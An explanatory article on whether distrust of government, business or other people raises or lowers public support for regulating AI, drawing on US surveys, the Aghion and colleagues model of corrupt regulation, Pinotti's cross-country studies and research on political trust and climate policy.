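# Does public distrust raise or lower support for regulating AI?

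## What do surveys mean by trust and by support for regulation?

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules on how companies develop AI systems and how people may use them. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the European Union stresses precaution and public authority, the United States stresses innovation and markets, and China combines rapid development with central political control. Lundgren and Tallberg add that public opinion increasingly limits which of these options elected politicians can pursue. Pollsters now ask about the subject several times a year, and their American results look odd when compared with one another.

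Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US citizens that began on the same day, found that 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI and 8% said "too much". Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the "too little" share at 68% in June and July, a rise well within sampling error.

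Pew and Annenberg surveyed different people, so nobody can say exactly how many Americans hold both views. But if 67% lack confidence in the government to regulate AI well and 65% want more regulation, at least 32% (67 + 65 − 100), or roughly a third, must hold both. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 44%.

Some of the oddity goes away once it is clear whom people distrust and what they are supporting.

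### Trust in whom?

Social trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. Researchers usually measure it with a single question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with others. Americans have come to trust each other less in recent decades, according to Pew Research Center's *The American People Are in a Sour Mood* (2026). The polling company Ipsos asks a related question in its yearly AI survey, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces. It asks whether respondents "trust people not to discriminate or show bias toward any group", which makes it a poor substitute for the general question because it is only about prejudice.

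Trust in companies is confidence that firms, here mainly those that build AI, will act responsibly without anyone forcing them to. Pew asked how much confidence people have in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59% of Americans had little or none. Ipsos asked more narrowly whether companies that use AI will protect "my personal data". Answers to the two questions can easily differ, because someone may trust a firm with their address but not trust it to hold back a dangerous product that would make money.

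Trust in government is general confidence in the national government, whatever the policy. Since 1958, surveys have asked Americans, in much the same words, how often they trust the federal government to do the right thing. In 1958, 73% said almost always or most of the time (Pew Research Center, 2025). In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, 5% said just about all the time, 19% said most of the time, and 31% said rarely or never (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (2026) reports a lower trusting share, 17–20% between May 2025 and March 2026.

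None of those questions mentions AI. Confidence in the regulator is the narrower belief that a government is able and willing to regulate AI well, and the 67% figure concerns this belief. A person who thinks Washington usually does the wrong thing can still expect a specialist AI agency to be competent, and it is also possible to like the government but doubt that any legislator understands the technology.

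Measured confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends heavily on the wording of the question. In spring 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey. Pew asked that spring about regulating AI *effectively*, and 44% trusted the government to do so while 47% did not. In February 2026, Pew used a five-step scale, and 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, 20% had some, 41% not too much and 26% none (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 44% and the 5% come from different questionnaires, so the difference between them does not show that confidence collapsed.

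People also trust or distrust AI itself. In February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI not much or not at all. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used separate statements to measure trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. They distinguished this trust from perceived risk, which is how harmful a person expects AI to be to themselves, their country or humanity. For example, someone can trust a chatbot to give train times and still fear what later AI systems will do.

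A survey index labelled "trust" can also measure other beliefs. Bullock and colleagues' "government trust" index averages three answers. One is about how far people trust governments as a part of AI systems, and the other two are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A respondent who thinks the state has ample power over AI companies, and would abuse it, therefore gets a fairly high "trust" score. The researchers warn that the index fits beliefs about competence in enforcing AI rules better than it fits trust in government broadly, and they also report results for the trust question alone.

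### Support for what?

Demand for regulation is how much regulation people say they want, as distinct from how much exists. It too comes in several kinds.

The mildest form of support for regulation is agreement that AI needs rules at all. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". This statement is easy to accept, because even a person who thinks the existing rules are enough can give it a 7.

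Whether people want more rules than there are now is a separate question, because the answer depends partly on what they believe their government has already done. Annenberg asked this kind of question. "Too little" was a more common answer among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative (83%), but 43% of those who expected a very positive impact also gave it. The size of the overall majority, 65%, is also less solid than it sounds. In a 2025 survey across the 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far, but more than a third were not sure.

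Slowing or banning some development is a much stronger demand. In 2023, Bullock and colleagues asked Americans whether they supported government regulation "that slows down AI development", and whether they supported bans on, for example, AI smarter than humans. Supporting these policies is different from thinking AI is developing too quickly, as 64% of US adults did in September 2026 (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That result doesn't show whether they thought anyone should do something about the pace, or who should do it.

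The last kind of support is support for a particular overseer. Annenberg's survey offered the federal government and the states as options. Lundgren and Tallberg compared government regulation with self-regulation, in which technology companies write and enforce their own rules. They used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random so that researchers can isolate the effect of each feature.

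Voters can want caution on AI without choosing the federal government to oversee it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI over rapid advancement. Asked who should oversee it, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Since only 35% chose Congress or the president, at least roughly 45% of voters wanted caution but chose neither. A voter could consistently want AI companies to go carefully and prefer that her state supervise them, which would put her high on caution and low on support for a federal regulator. Yet in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A voter who prefers state supervision could well give that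 answer too.

### Two expectations that pull in opposite directions

Distrust of business may increase demand for rules. People who think firms hide dangers and leave others to face the consequences have more reason to want a regulator than people who think firms behave well unprompted. Bullock and colleagues cite precedents from energy policy, where people with less trust in industry were more supportive of limits on fossil fuel use, and people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of regulating petrol supply. Some economists expect distrust of other people in general to have the same effect, even where citizens think the state is corrupt.

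The rival expectation is that distrust of government reduces demand for regulation. A rule can raise prices or delay products, and its benefits depend on officials writing it sensibly and enforcing it honestly. Someone who expects officials to do this badly, or to favor the companies, will see mostly the drawbacks. The precedents come from environmental policy, where Bullock and colleagues cite several studies in which people who trusted their government more were more willing to accept taxes, regulations and bans.

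Both expectations can be true, since they concern distrust of different institutions. They would be easy to test if some people distrusted only companies and others only governments. But many people distrust both, and the two expected effects on their support for regulation are opposite, so separating the effects requires some statistics.

### Correlations, coefficients and countries

A raw correlation measures how closely two answers move together before anything else is held constant. It runs from −1 (one always falls in proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (they always rise and fall in proportion). In the 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults by Bullock and colleagues, trust in governments and trust in companies had a correlation of 0.68, which is high for survey answers. Trust in governments and support for slowing AI down had a correlation of −0.28, so people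 who trusted governments less tended to want the slowdown more. Taken alone, that seems to count against the idea that distrust of government removes demand for regulation.

But those people also tended to distrust companies, and trust in companies had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI. Perhaps distrust of companies explains the whole pattern. To check, researchers use a standardised coefficient: the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in one predictor while the others are held constant. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers spread around their average.) With only two predictors, the three correlations are enough to work it out by hand. For trust in governments, holding trust in companies constant:

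(−0.28 − (−0.41 × 0.68)) ÷ (1 − 0.68²) = (−0.28 + 0.279) ÷ 0.538 ≈ 0

In Bullock and colleagues' data, people who trust governments more tend to be less supportive of an AI slowdown, but this correlation disappears among people with equal trust in companies. When Bullock and colleagues also controlled for trust in AI itself, age, income, politics and other background characteristics, the coefficient on trust in governments became positive, at 0.09.

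The coefficient of 0.09 is small, though. Support for slowing AI had a standard deviation of 1.56 points on its seven-point scale, so 0.09 amounts to about 0.14 of a point. "Held constant" refers to a statistical adjustment. The researchers compared people who differed in trust; they did not change anyone's trust to see how their opinions changed. A coefficient of this kind can rule out some explanations, but it cannot show that trust is the cause.

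Comparisons between countries bring a separate trap: a pattern across countries need not hold among the people within them. Suppose there are three countries of equal size, with these invented figures:

| Country | People who trust the government | Trusters who want more AI rules | Distrusters who want more AI rules | Everyone who wants more AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 80% | 82% |
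| B | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 40% | 48% |

Across the three countries, the share of people who want more rules drops from 82% to 48% as trust in government rises from 20% to 80%. These national totals alone would suggest that distrust raises demand for regulation, but within each country, people who trust the government are 10 points more likely to want more rules. Something else about the countries sets the overall level of demand. Perhaps companies in A behave worse, or perhaps C already has strict rules and its citizens are content with them.

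Surveying individuals doesn't remove the problem by itself. If we pool everyone from the three countries into one sample, 62% of trusters and 68% of distrusters want more rules. The direction is wrong again, because most of the distrusters live in A. Researchers usually correct for this by giving each country its own baseline (country fixed effects), so that Germans are compared with Germans and Indians with Indians. Lundgren and Tallberg do this when they estimate which individuals support regulation. But such an estimate can't explain why one country as a whole wants more regulation than another.

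## Why would people who distrust their government want it to regulate business?

People in countries with bad governments often want more government intervention, even though it gives more power over companies to officials who may take bribes. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians wanted the government to control wages by law, while fewer than half did in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) argued that this can be rational. People who expect businesses to harm them may prefer corrupt officials to no officials, provided that the officials still keep some harmful businesses out.

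Their argument concerns business in general. It applies to any industry that can harm outsiders, which is why it matters for AI.

### A model of corrupt regulation

In the model, people first become civic or uncivic, a choice Aghion and colleagues think families make for their children. Only civic people try to avoid harming strangers. The civic share of the population, α (alpha), also represents social trust, because people in the model correctly judge how many of their neighbours are civic.

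Each person can then do routine work, which counts as producing 0 and harms nobody, or start a business. A business produces an amount y that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average is 1/2. If the owner is uncivic, the business also imposes an externality, e, on the rest of society, such as pollution, dangerous goods or cheating. The published paper assumes that e is greater than 1, so even the most productive uncivic business does more harm than good.

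Next, people vote on whether to leave business open to everyone or require each new firm to get a permit from an official. Officials come from the same population, so the same share of them is civic. Officials cannot tell who is civic or how productive a business would be. A civic official refuses everyone for fear of the externality. An uncivic official sells permits, and only uncivic entrepreneurs will pay.

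If the official asks for a bribe of b, only people whose business would produce more than b will pay. They make up a share 1 − b of the uncivic applicants, so the official expects b × (1 − b) from each uncivic applicant. A bribe of 0.3 brings in 0.21 on average, and so does a bribe of 0.7, because fewer people will pay the larger amount. The official gets the most by asking for 1/2, which brings in 0.25 on average.

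With no regulation everyone starts a business, and society's net output is average production minus the harm done by the uncivic:

A = 1/2 − (1 − α)e

(The published version adds a very small productivity bonus for civic people, which matters only for breaking ties.)

With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic entrepreneur meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)². Half of those entrepreneurs can afford the bribe, and their businesses produce 3/4 on average. Net output is therefore:

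R = ((1 − α)²/2) × (3/4 − e)

The bribe itself drops out, since it only moves money from one citizen to another.

Here is what the two formulas give when e = 1, the very edge of the range that the published paper allows and the easiest value to work with:

| Civic share (α) | Open entry (A) | Corrupt regulation (R) | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.500 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.250 | −0.070 | 0 |
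| 46% | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.250 | −0.008 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Regulation beats open entry in the top two rows and loses in the bottom two. To find the exact crossing point, α*, set A equal to R and write u for the uncivic share, 1 − α. This gives:

(3/4 − e)u² + 2eu − 1 = 0

For e = 1 this becomes u² − 8u + 4 = 0, so u = 4 − √12 ≈ 0.54 and α* ≈ 0.46. People vote for regulation if less than about 46% of the population is civic. When businesses can do more harm, people need to trust each other more before they will leave business alone, so the crossing point rises to about 0.63 at e = 1.5. The 2008 manuscript of the paper assumed only that e is greater than 1/2, and at e = 0.6 the crossing point is about 0.24.

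People who distrust their government can still want it to regulate business because, as Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." In the top row of the table, where nobody is civic, corrupt regulation loses 0.125, while no regulation loses 0.5. Corrupt regulation loses less because officials who sell permits still keep out the half of businesses that can't afford the bribe, and those businesses would have done harm while producing very little.

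A total ban would be better still, at 0, but a market economy in the model cannot choose one. People in a distrustful society therefore live under heavy, corrupt regulation and want even more control than they have. They want that extra control only when businesses do a lot of harm (e above 3/4). At e = 0.6 and with nobody civic, corrupt regulation yields +0.075, which is better than a ban. The bribe then works like a crude pollution tax that only the more productive firms can pay. At either level of harm, distrustful people in the model prefer corrupt rules to none.

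### Why a distrustful society stays distrustful

People in the model also choose whether to be civic. Under regulation, an uncivic person expects to earn 1/8 × (1 − α) from running a business after paying the bribe, plus 1/4 × (1 − α) from taking bribes. A civic person earns neither, so everyone becomes uncivic, α falls to 0, and the voters' low opinion of one another turns out to be correct.

Without regulation there are no bribes to collect, so the small productivity bonus is enough to make everyone civic. α rises to 1, nobody does any harm, and nobody sees a reason for rules. Economists call both this outcome and the distrustful one equilibria, meaning that no single person gains by acting differently. With e = 1, each person ends up with about 0.5 in the trusting society and −0.125 in the distrustful one. A person who turned civic alone in the distrustful society would lose 3/8 without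 noticeably reducing the total harm.

In this model, distrust creates demand for regulation, and regulation in turn discourages people from becoming trustworthy. The second effect does not hold in general. In Carlin, Dorobantu and Viswanathan's (2008) model of trust in markets, regulation and trust are substitutes where social capital is valuable, but may be complements where its value is low. Whether rules on AI would raise or lower trust is an open question.

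### Distrust of business and distrust of officials

The model uses one number, α, for the honesty of both entrepreneurs and officials. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means that distrust of companies and distrust of government always rise and fall together. Aghion and colleagues support this choice by citing evidence that officials behave much like the people they come from. Still, many people trust one group more than the other.

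The formulas can separate distrust of entrepreneurs from distrust of officials if e stays at 1, α describes only entrepreneurs, and officials are treated as a separate group. If all officials are honest, they let nobody in, so regulation yields 0 and is better than open entry whenever fewer than 50% of entrepreneurs are civic. If all officials take bribes, regulation is better only when fewer than 43% of entrepreneurs are civic.

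The drop is surprisingly small, partly because every citizen in the original model also works as an official at night, so the bribes stay in the community. If officials are instead outsiders who keep the money, voters lose the bribes as well as suffering the harm, and the cut-off falls to 20%.

Even in this model, distrust of officials alone makes regulation less attractive, which agrees with the many surveys in which distrust of government lowers support for rules. The demand for regulation comes from distrust of business. For example, a voter might think that every regulator takes bribes and that only 10% of AI companies would behave well without rules. She should still want regulation, even if the regulators keep the bribes. If she thinks 30% of the companies would behave well, she should want regulation only if the officials are honest.

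### The evidence across countries

Aghion and colleagues measured social trust using answers to the standard question of whether most people can be trusted, taken from four waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2003. To measure regulation, they mostly used the number of steps an entrepreneur had to complete in 1999 to open a business legally. They had both measures for 57 countries.

Distrustful countries had more steps. R², the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, was 0.32. After the researchers held income, education and population constant, the relationship remained: a country with 10 percentage points more distrust had about 15% more steps. They also compared distrust with other kinds of regulation and with what people said they wanted:

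| Measure compared with social distrust | R² |
|---|---|
| Steps needed to open a business | 0.32 |
| Companies' freedom to set prices (lower where distrust is higher) | 0.34 |
| State regulation of the minimum wage | 0.65 |
| Rigidity of employment law | 0.11 |
| Public support for government control of wages | 0.33 |
| Public support for government control of prices | 0.16 |
| Public support for government control of electricity | 0.20 |

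The figures for price freedom, the minimum wage, and support for controlling prices and electricity come from the 2008 manuscript and are not in the main text of the published article. The highest figure, 0.65, is based on only 21 mostly rich countries. The three figures on public support come from about 20 countries and matter most here because they concern demand for regulation, whereas a country could have many rules simply because industry insiders lobbied for them. But support for wage control was also higher in countries with more rigid employment law (R² = 0.39), so what people wanted was at least related to the rules they had.

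Finland, Norway and Sweden don't fit this pattern, because they have very high social trust but rigid employment law. Aghion and colleagues reply that these countries do fit on a different measure, state regulation of the minimum wage. This is true, but the model gives no reason why trust should affect minimum wages and not employment contracts, so they are in effect choosing the measure that fits their theory.

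A bigger problem is that the correlation between distrust and regulation does not hold among poor countries. Controlling for education and population helps, but not enough to make it hold. The researchers note that several outliers are formerly socialist countries with high distrust and little regulation, and argue that these countries had not yet reached an equilibrium. That is reasonable for countries that had just dismantled a planned economy, but it does not obviously explain the poor countries that had no such upheaval, where one would most expect people to ask corrupt governments for more control.

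The correlation also may not mean that distrust causes regulation. France and its former colonies tend to have both less trust and more regulation than countries with English common law, so legal history might produce the whole pattern. Aghion and colleagues considered using legal history to isolate the effect of regulation on trust, but decided against it because colonisers brought their beliefs along with their laws. In their summary of the paper, they describe their evidence on demand for regulation as "consistent with, if not proving," an effect of distrust on regulation.

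Pinotti's *Trust and Regulation* (2009) partly addresses this worry, using data from 51 countries and a similar measure of entry rules. Holding income and population constant, Pinotti found that 10 percentage points more trust went with about 18% fewer steps to open a business. The figure fell to about 12% after he also controlled for whether a country had a British legal system, so legal history explains a fair part of the relationship but not all of it.

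A chapter in *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) criticises Aghion and colleagues for relying "purely on correlation across countries in one time period". The criticism is right that they could not test causation in both directions, but too harsh about the data, since they also compared individuals within countries and followed changes in beliefs over a decade.

### Do distrustful individuals want more control?

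Legal history, national income and existing regulation are the same for everyone in a country, so they can't explain differences between people living there. Aghion and colleagues compared people within countries, using up to about 75,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and controlling for age, gender, education and income.

People who distrusted others were more likely to say that competition is harmful and that the government should take more responsibility for providing for people. The differences were small, at 0.10 and 0.16 of a point on ten-point scales. Distrust of major companies was more strongly linked to both answers (0.39 and 0.20). Distrust of civil servants was linked to a slightly greater dislike of competition (0.08), but had no clear relationship with wanting more government responsibility (0.03, well within the margin of error).

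These numbers fit the idea that support for regulation comes mostly from distrust of business, but they are weaker evidence about regulation than the paper's summary suggests. Someone can want the government to provide more for people because she wants better pensions, and have no opinion on business rules. The researchers also estimated the effect of each kind of distrust separately. Since people who distrust civil servants often distrust companies too, part of the 0.08 for distrust of civil servants may reflect distrust of companies.

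A 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries gave a similar ranking. Respondents chose between saying that a market economy is always best and saying that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable. Distrust of other people raised the chance of choosing planning by 4.0 percentage points, about twice the effect of being unemployed. Distrust of the government raised it by 3.2 points, distrust of banks by 5.7 and distrust of foreign companies by 7.8. People who distrusted their government were, if anything, more favourable to a state-run economy. This is the closest the paper comes to showing its paradox directly in individuals, although it again estimated the effect of each kind of distrust separately.

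Pinotti used a better question from the World Values Survey, which asked people in 32 European countries, including Turkey, to place themselves between "The state should give more freedom to firms" and "The state should control firms more effectively". More than 37,000 people answered both this and the trust question between 1999 and 2002.

When Pinotti pooled people from all countries, those who trusted others had about 30% lower odds of wanting more control. Comparing people only with their compatriots cut this gap to 15%, and controlling for age, gender, income and schooling cut it to 12%. At that size, if half of distrustful people want more control, about 47% of otherwise similar trusting people do. A modest effect remains, but much of the raw pattern came from differences between countries.

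Pinotti then added trust in parliament, in civil servants and in the courts. None of these had a detectable relationship with demand for control, and the effect of social trust barely changed. In the version with the most control variables, people who trusted civil servants wanted slightly more control of firms, with odds about 6% higher. Pinotti did not include trust in companies, so the effect of social trust may reflect that instead. People who distrust the state often want control of business, but the results still suggest that their distrust of the state is not the reason.

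Aghion and colleagues emphasise that distrustful people want regulation even from corrupt officials, but Pinotti found that corruption weakens the effect of distrust. Among countries at the same level of economic development, distrust raised demand for control more where officials were less corrupt. Taken at face value, his estimates imply that the effect reverses slightly in a country of average development whose corruption is one standard deviation worse than average (from −0.12 to +0.05 in the units of his model, where negative numbers mean that trusting people want less control).

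Countries like that are unusual, because corruption and poverty usually go together, and poverty had the opposite effect. In a country one standard deviation below average on both counts, the coefficient would be −0.24, twice the average. Pinotti attributes this to more severe market failures in poorer countries, such as dirtier technology, which give people there more to fear from an uncontrolled firm. He also compared eastern and western Germany, which by then had shared the same formal institutions for about a decade. Distrust went with a much greater demand for control in the poorer east than in the west, where the relationship was not statistically significant. The sample included only about 700 people from each half, so this comparison deserves less weight.

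Distrust raised the demand for control among people with little schooling, but had essentially no relationship with it among highly educated people. Pinotti suggests that less educated people are more exposed to some market failures, for instance when sellers know more than buyers. That may be true, but his model doesn't predict that the effect should vanish among highly educated people.

### Does regulation fail, or do people regulate where things are failing?

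The obvious objection to corrupt regulation is that it doesn't work. Countries with more rules for starting a business tend to have larger shadow economies and, though the evidence is weaker, more water pollution. Many economists have concluded that such rules mainly benefit insiders, such as officials and established firms.

Pinotti argues that this reasoning reverses cause and effect. In his model, some people would pollute whenever it was profitable, and distrustful voters support red tape because it limits business activity and therefore pollution. Untrustworthy societies then have both a lot of pollution and a lot of rules, even if the rules reduce pollution somewhat.

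The data give this some support. Across countries, more entry rules went with slightly more water pollution, though the estimate was not statistically significant. Once Pinotti held trust constant, more rules went with less pollution, but part of that change came from dropping countries without trust data. In the remaining countries, the relationship was already close to zero before he held trust constant. The link between rules and the shadow economy also shrank until it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Pinotti then used differences in population to predict how much countries regulate, because population is almost unrelated to trust. This again gave a negative estimate for pollution, but the margin of error was too large to rule out no effect.

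The published version, *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures* (2012), kept the main conclusions, and Cline, Williamson and Xiong later similarly concluded that lack of trust matters more than business regulation in explaining inefficient markets. People who ask for regulation in a distrustful country are therefore not necessarily ignoring what they see around them, though none of this shows that entry rules are a good way to reduce pollution.

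Pinotti also checked whether support for regulation comes mainly from insiders. About half of all respondents favoured more control of firms, and politicians and senior officials were no more in favour than anyone else. Self-employed people were strongly against it. These results are evidence against the view that regulation is only a way for insiders to enrich themselves.

### What happened after socialism ended

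Aghion and colleagues used the collapse of communism as something closer to an experiment. In their model, a socialist economy is one where the state has banned private business. If a low-trust society lifts the ban and lets officials hand out permits instead, they predict that output will fall, corruption will rise, people will ask for more state control, and trust will fall further.

Distrust was already high when the transition from socialism began. In 1990, people in socialist or newly post-socialist countries were 17 percentage points more likely to distrust others than people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. Output then fell in all the transition countries, and by 2006, 81% of households there thought corruption had increased since 1989.

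Attitudes also moved in the predicted direction. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought accepting a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in the transition countries than in the OECD. Hostility to competition also rose more, by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Support for government ownership of business rose by a similar amount relative to the OECD, but that estimate is much less statistically certain. So people who had just seen corruption increase, much of it among officials, wanted the state to do more.

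The evidence on trust is weaker. Distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 percentage points more than in the OECD. But distrust of other people, which is central to the model, rose by only 2.5 points more, well within the margin of error. In the 2008 manuscript, this figure was 6.3 points and marginally significant. The published article's claim that the findings "confirm all the predictions of the model" is too strong.

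It is also hard to separate the effects of liberalisation from those of everything else that happened. Many people lost their jobs and savings in the 1990s, and that alone might have turned them against markets. The researchers found that measures of unemployment, economic growth and inequality explained the change in attitudes less well than living in a transition country did.

Aghion and colleagues also compared generations. They argued that if people merely missed the old days, distrust should have risen most among the old. It rose most among the young, as the model implies, since younger people are still forming their beliefs. But older people, though more trusting, favoured government ownership more. Aghion and colleagues explain that retired people suffer from dishonest businesses and cannot profit from starting one. This is plausible, and it shows that what people stand to gain or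 lose can outweigh trust.

### Punishment instead of protection

Everyone in the models so far wants regulation because it reduces harm. Di Tella and MacCulloch (2009), in *Why Doesn't Capitalism Flow to Poor Countries?*, suggest that people may also want it to punish businesspeople. When people see corruption, they conclude that the rich got rich by cheating. They then vote for regulation as punishment, even if they know that it will slow growth and create more corruption. The researchers compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Players often refuse insulting offers, although refusing costs them money.

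Di Tella and MacCulloch used the 1995 World Values Survey to compare people within 46 countries. Those who believed that almost all public officials were corrupt were 6 percentage points more likely to place themselves on the left than those who thought few or none were. They were also 2 points more likely to favour government ownership of business, which is a tiny effect. The researchers acknowledge that the direction of causation is uncertain, because left-wing people may be quicker to see corruption.

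In 72 countries between 1982 and 1994, increases in corruption tended to come before gains by left-wing parties, but not the other way around. The data covered only three four-year periods, and the link between corruption and later left-wing gains was significant only at the 10% level, so it is suggestive at best.

In a 2006 Gallup survey of more than 68,000 people in 80 countries, people who thought corruption was widespread in business were more likely to have felt angry the day before. This relationship was weaker in countries where starting a business required more procedures, and almost absent where the number of procedures was average. People who thought corruption was widespread in government were also more likely to have felt angry, but that relationship did not clearly vary with the number of procedures. These results are what we would expect if regulating business calms people who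 are angry at business. But countries with many procedures differ from others in many other ways, which could also explain the results.

Di Tella and MacCulloch distinguish between officials extorting money from honest firms and firms buying favours from officials, and argue that the second kind of corruption makes people blame business. Aghion and colleagues are therefore not quite fair when they complain that this account does not explain why corrupt government leads people to want more government. But the 1995 survey question asked only about bribe-taking by public officials, so the answers don't show whom people blamed.

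It is also unclear why angry voters would choose regulation when higher taxes would hurt the rich too, probably at less cost to everyone else. Di Tella and MacCulloch call this perhaps the main weakness of their theory and offer only tentative answers. One is that regulation lowers the social standing of businesspeople in a way that taxes do not.

People with these two motives would react differently to the same events. Someone who wants protection should lose interest in a regulator that visibly fails to prevent harm, and should keep wanting rules after a few guilty executives go to prison, whereas the prison sentences might satisfy someone who wants punishment. Di Tella and MacCulloch point to South Korea, where General Park Chung Hee arrested prominent businessmen after the 1961 coup and had them paraded through Seoul with placards calling them corrupt. He later favoured big business groups,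 and his policies were extremely popular.

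## When does distrust of government lower support for regulation?

Americans lost much of their trust in the federal government after the 1960s. Over the same decades, public policy moved to the right, although the public did not become more conservative. Hetherington argued in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that the loss of trust explains much of this shift. Using surveys of individuals and national trends, he found that as trust fell, so did support for welfare, food stamps and programmes aimed at racial minorities. The federal government would have to deliver most progressive policies, so people who lost faith in it became less willing to support them.

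This is almost the reverse of the pattern Aghion and colleagues described, in which people who think officials are corrupt still ask for more government control of business. Both patterns could exist if they concern different kinds of policy, and political scientists have a theory about which kinds depend on trust.

### Trust and sacrifice

Few voters can judge the design of a government programme, so many go by whether they think the government usually does what it should. This trust matters little when a policy costs them nothing. Someone who receives food stamps benefits whether or not she trusts the government, but a taxpayer who will never need them has to believe that the money will reach poor families, so his support should depend much more on trust. There is some evidence for this. Devine (2024), in *Political trust and redistribution preferences*, reports that earlier American research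 found that trust raised support for race-targeted programmes particularly among people who did not benefit from them financially.

Rudolph and Evans (2005), in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending*, extended the idea from sacrifices of money to sacrifices of principle. A conservative who believes in small government sacrifices a principle by supporting more spending, even if someone else pays for it, while a liberal does not. They found that trust in government had a significantly larger effect on support for both redistributive and other spending among conservatives than among liberals.

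Trusting the government can make liberals more supportive of policies that go against their ideology, so trust doesn't simply make people more left-wing. In *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* (2009), Rudolph found that trust raised support for tax cuts, but only among liberals. In an interview with Sides (2015), Hetherington and Rudolph gave the Iraq war as another example. Liberals who trusted the government during George W. Bush's presidency were much more likely to support the war than liberals who did not.

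The theory doesn't fit every case. Hetherington and Rudolph also told Sides that low trust had eroded support for Barack Obama's economic stimulus, but that trust was unrelated to support for cutting taxes as a stimulus. It is unclear why liberals would need trust to accept Bush's tax cuts but not these. Perhaps tax cuts felt like less of a sacrifice during a recession.

Trust also seems to affect people's views only on the issues they have in mind when they judge the government. Devine describes research by Hetherington and Husser, who found that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, political trust was related to Americans' views on foreign and defence policy but not to their views on redistribution. Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts Washington is probably thinking of taxes, wars or the president. Her answer may therefore be a poor guide to what she wants done about AI,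 and her confidence in the regulator should be a better one.

### Does losing trust change people's minds?

Nearly all the research above compares trusting people with distrustful people, who differ in many other ways. Experiments that change people's trust have mostly failed to change their policy views.

*Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (Peyton 2020) reports three American survey experiments that used material about political corruption to produce large increases in trust in government. Support for redistribution hardly changed, and the estimated effects were similar to those in two placebo experiments. Devine then ran four experiments in the UK with nearly 7,000 people, some of whom read that the policy would mean higher taxes. Trust should matter most when a policy raises taxes, but changing it still had a negligible effect.

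Devine also used a survey that followed about 12,600 people in Switzerland over 19 years. When someone's trust rose or fell, their support for redistribution didn't noticeably change, even several years later. More trusting people did favour more redistribution throughout, which suggests that some stable feature of a person shapes both attitudes.

Trust may have less influence on views about redistribution because people have firm opinions about it. Macdonald (2024) found a sizeable relationship between trust in government and support for spending on foreign aid, using both American panel data and one-off surveys. Taxpayers see little in return for foreign aid, so trust should matter more for this kind of policy. Even so, the sacrifice theory is much better supported as a description of who favours which policies than as a prediction that a scandal would change anyone's mind.

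### Taxes on pollution and rules for polluters

Environmental policy is closer to AI regulation than welfare is, because it too deals with harm that companies and consumers impose on others. Most people worry about the environment but reject the solution experts recommend most strongly, putting a price on pollution. Fairbrother, in *Trust and Public Support for Environmental Protection in Diverse National Contexts* (2016), found in two international surveys that this gap was due in substantial part to a lack of trust, particularly political trust. Several other studies, including Harring and Jagers (2013), also found that political trust helps explain support for environmental taxes.

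A tax is an unusual policy, though, because people hand over money and have to hope that officials won't waste it. To find out whether distrust also reduces support for other measures, Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025), in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, asked people in Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden about 16 climate policies. They randomly assigned people different versions of most policies, some of which drew attention to the costs or implied higher or lower costs.

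Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) reports that, among 6,000 respondents, regulations were generally the most popular kind of policy and taxes the least popular, with bans and subsidies in between. Respondents were relatively favourable to energy efficiency requirements for cars and buildings, for example. People with low political trust were less supportive of most policies, but not all. The difference was largest for policies that sounded expensive, and people with low trust reacted most strongly when the wording implied a higher cost.

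Policy experts generally think taxes are the cheapest way to reduce pollution, but the relevant cost here is the one people notice. Drivers see a fuel tax every time they fill up. An efficiency standard may also make a car more expensive, but the bill doesn't show how much of the price is due to the standard. Fairbrother and colleagues doubt that people generally understand rules can impose indirect costs on consumers.

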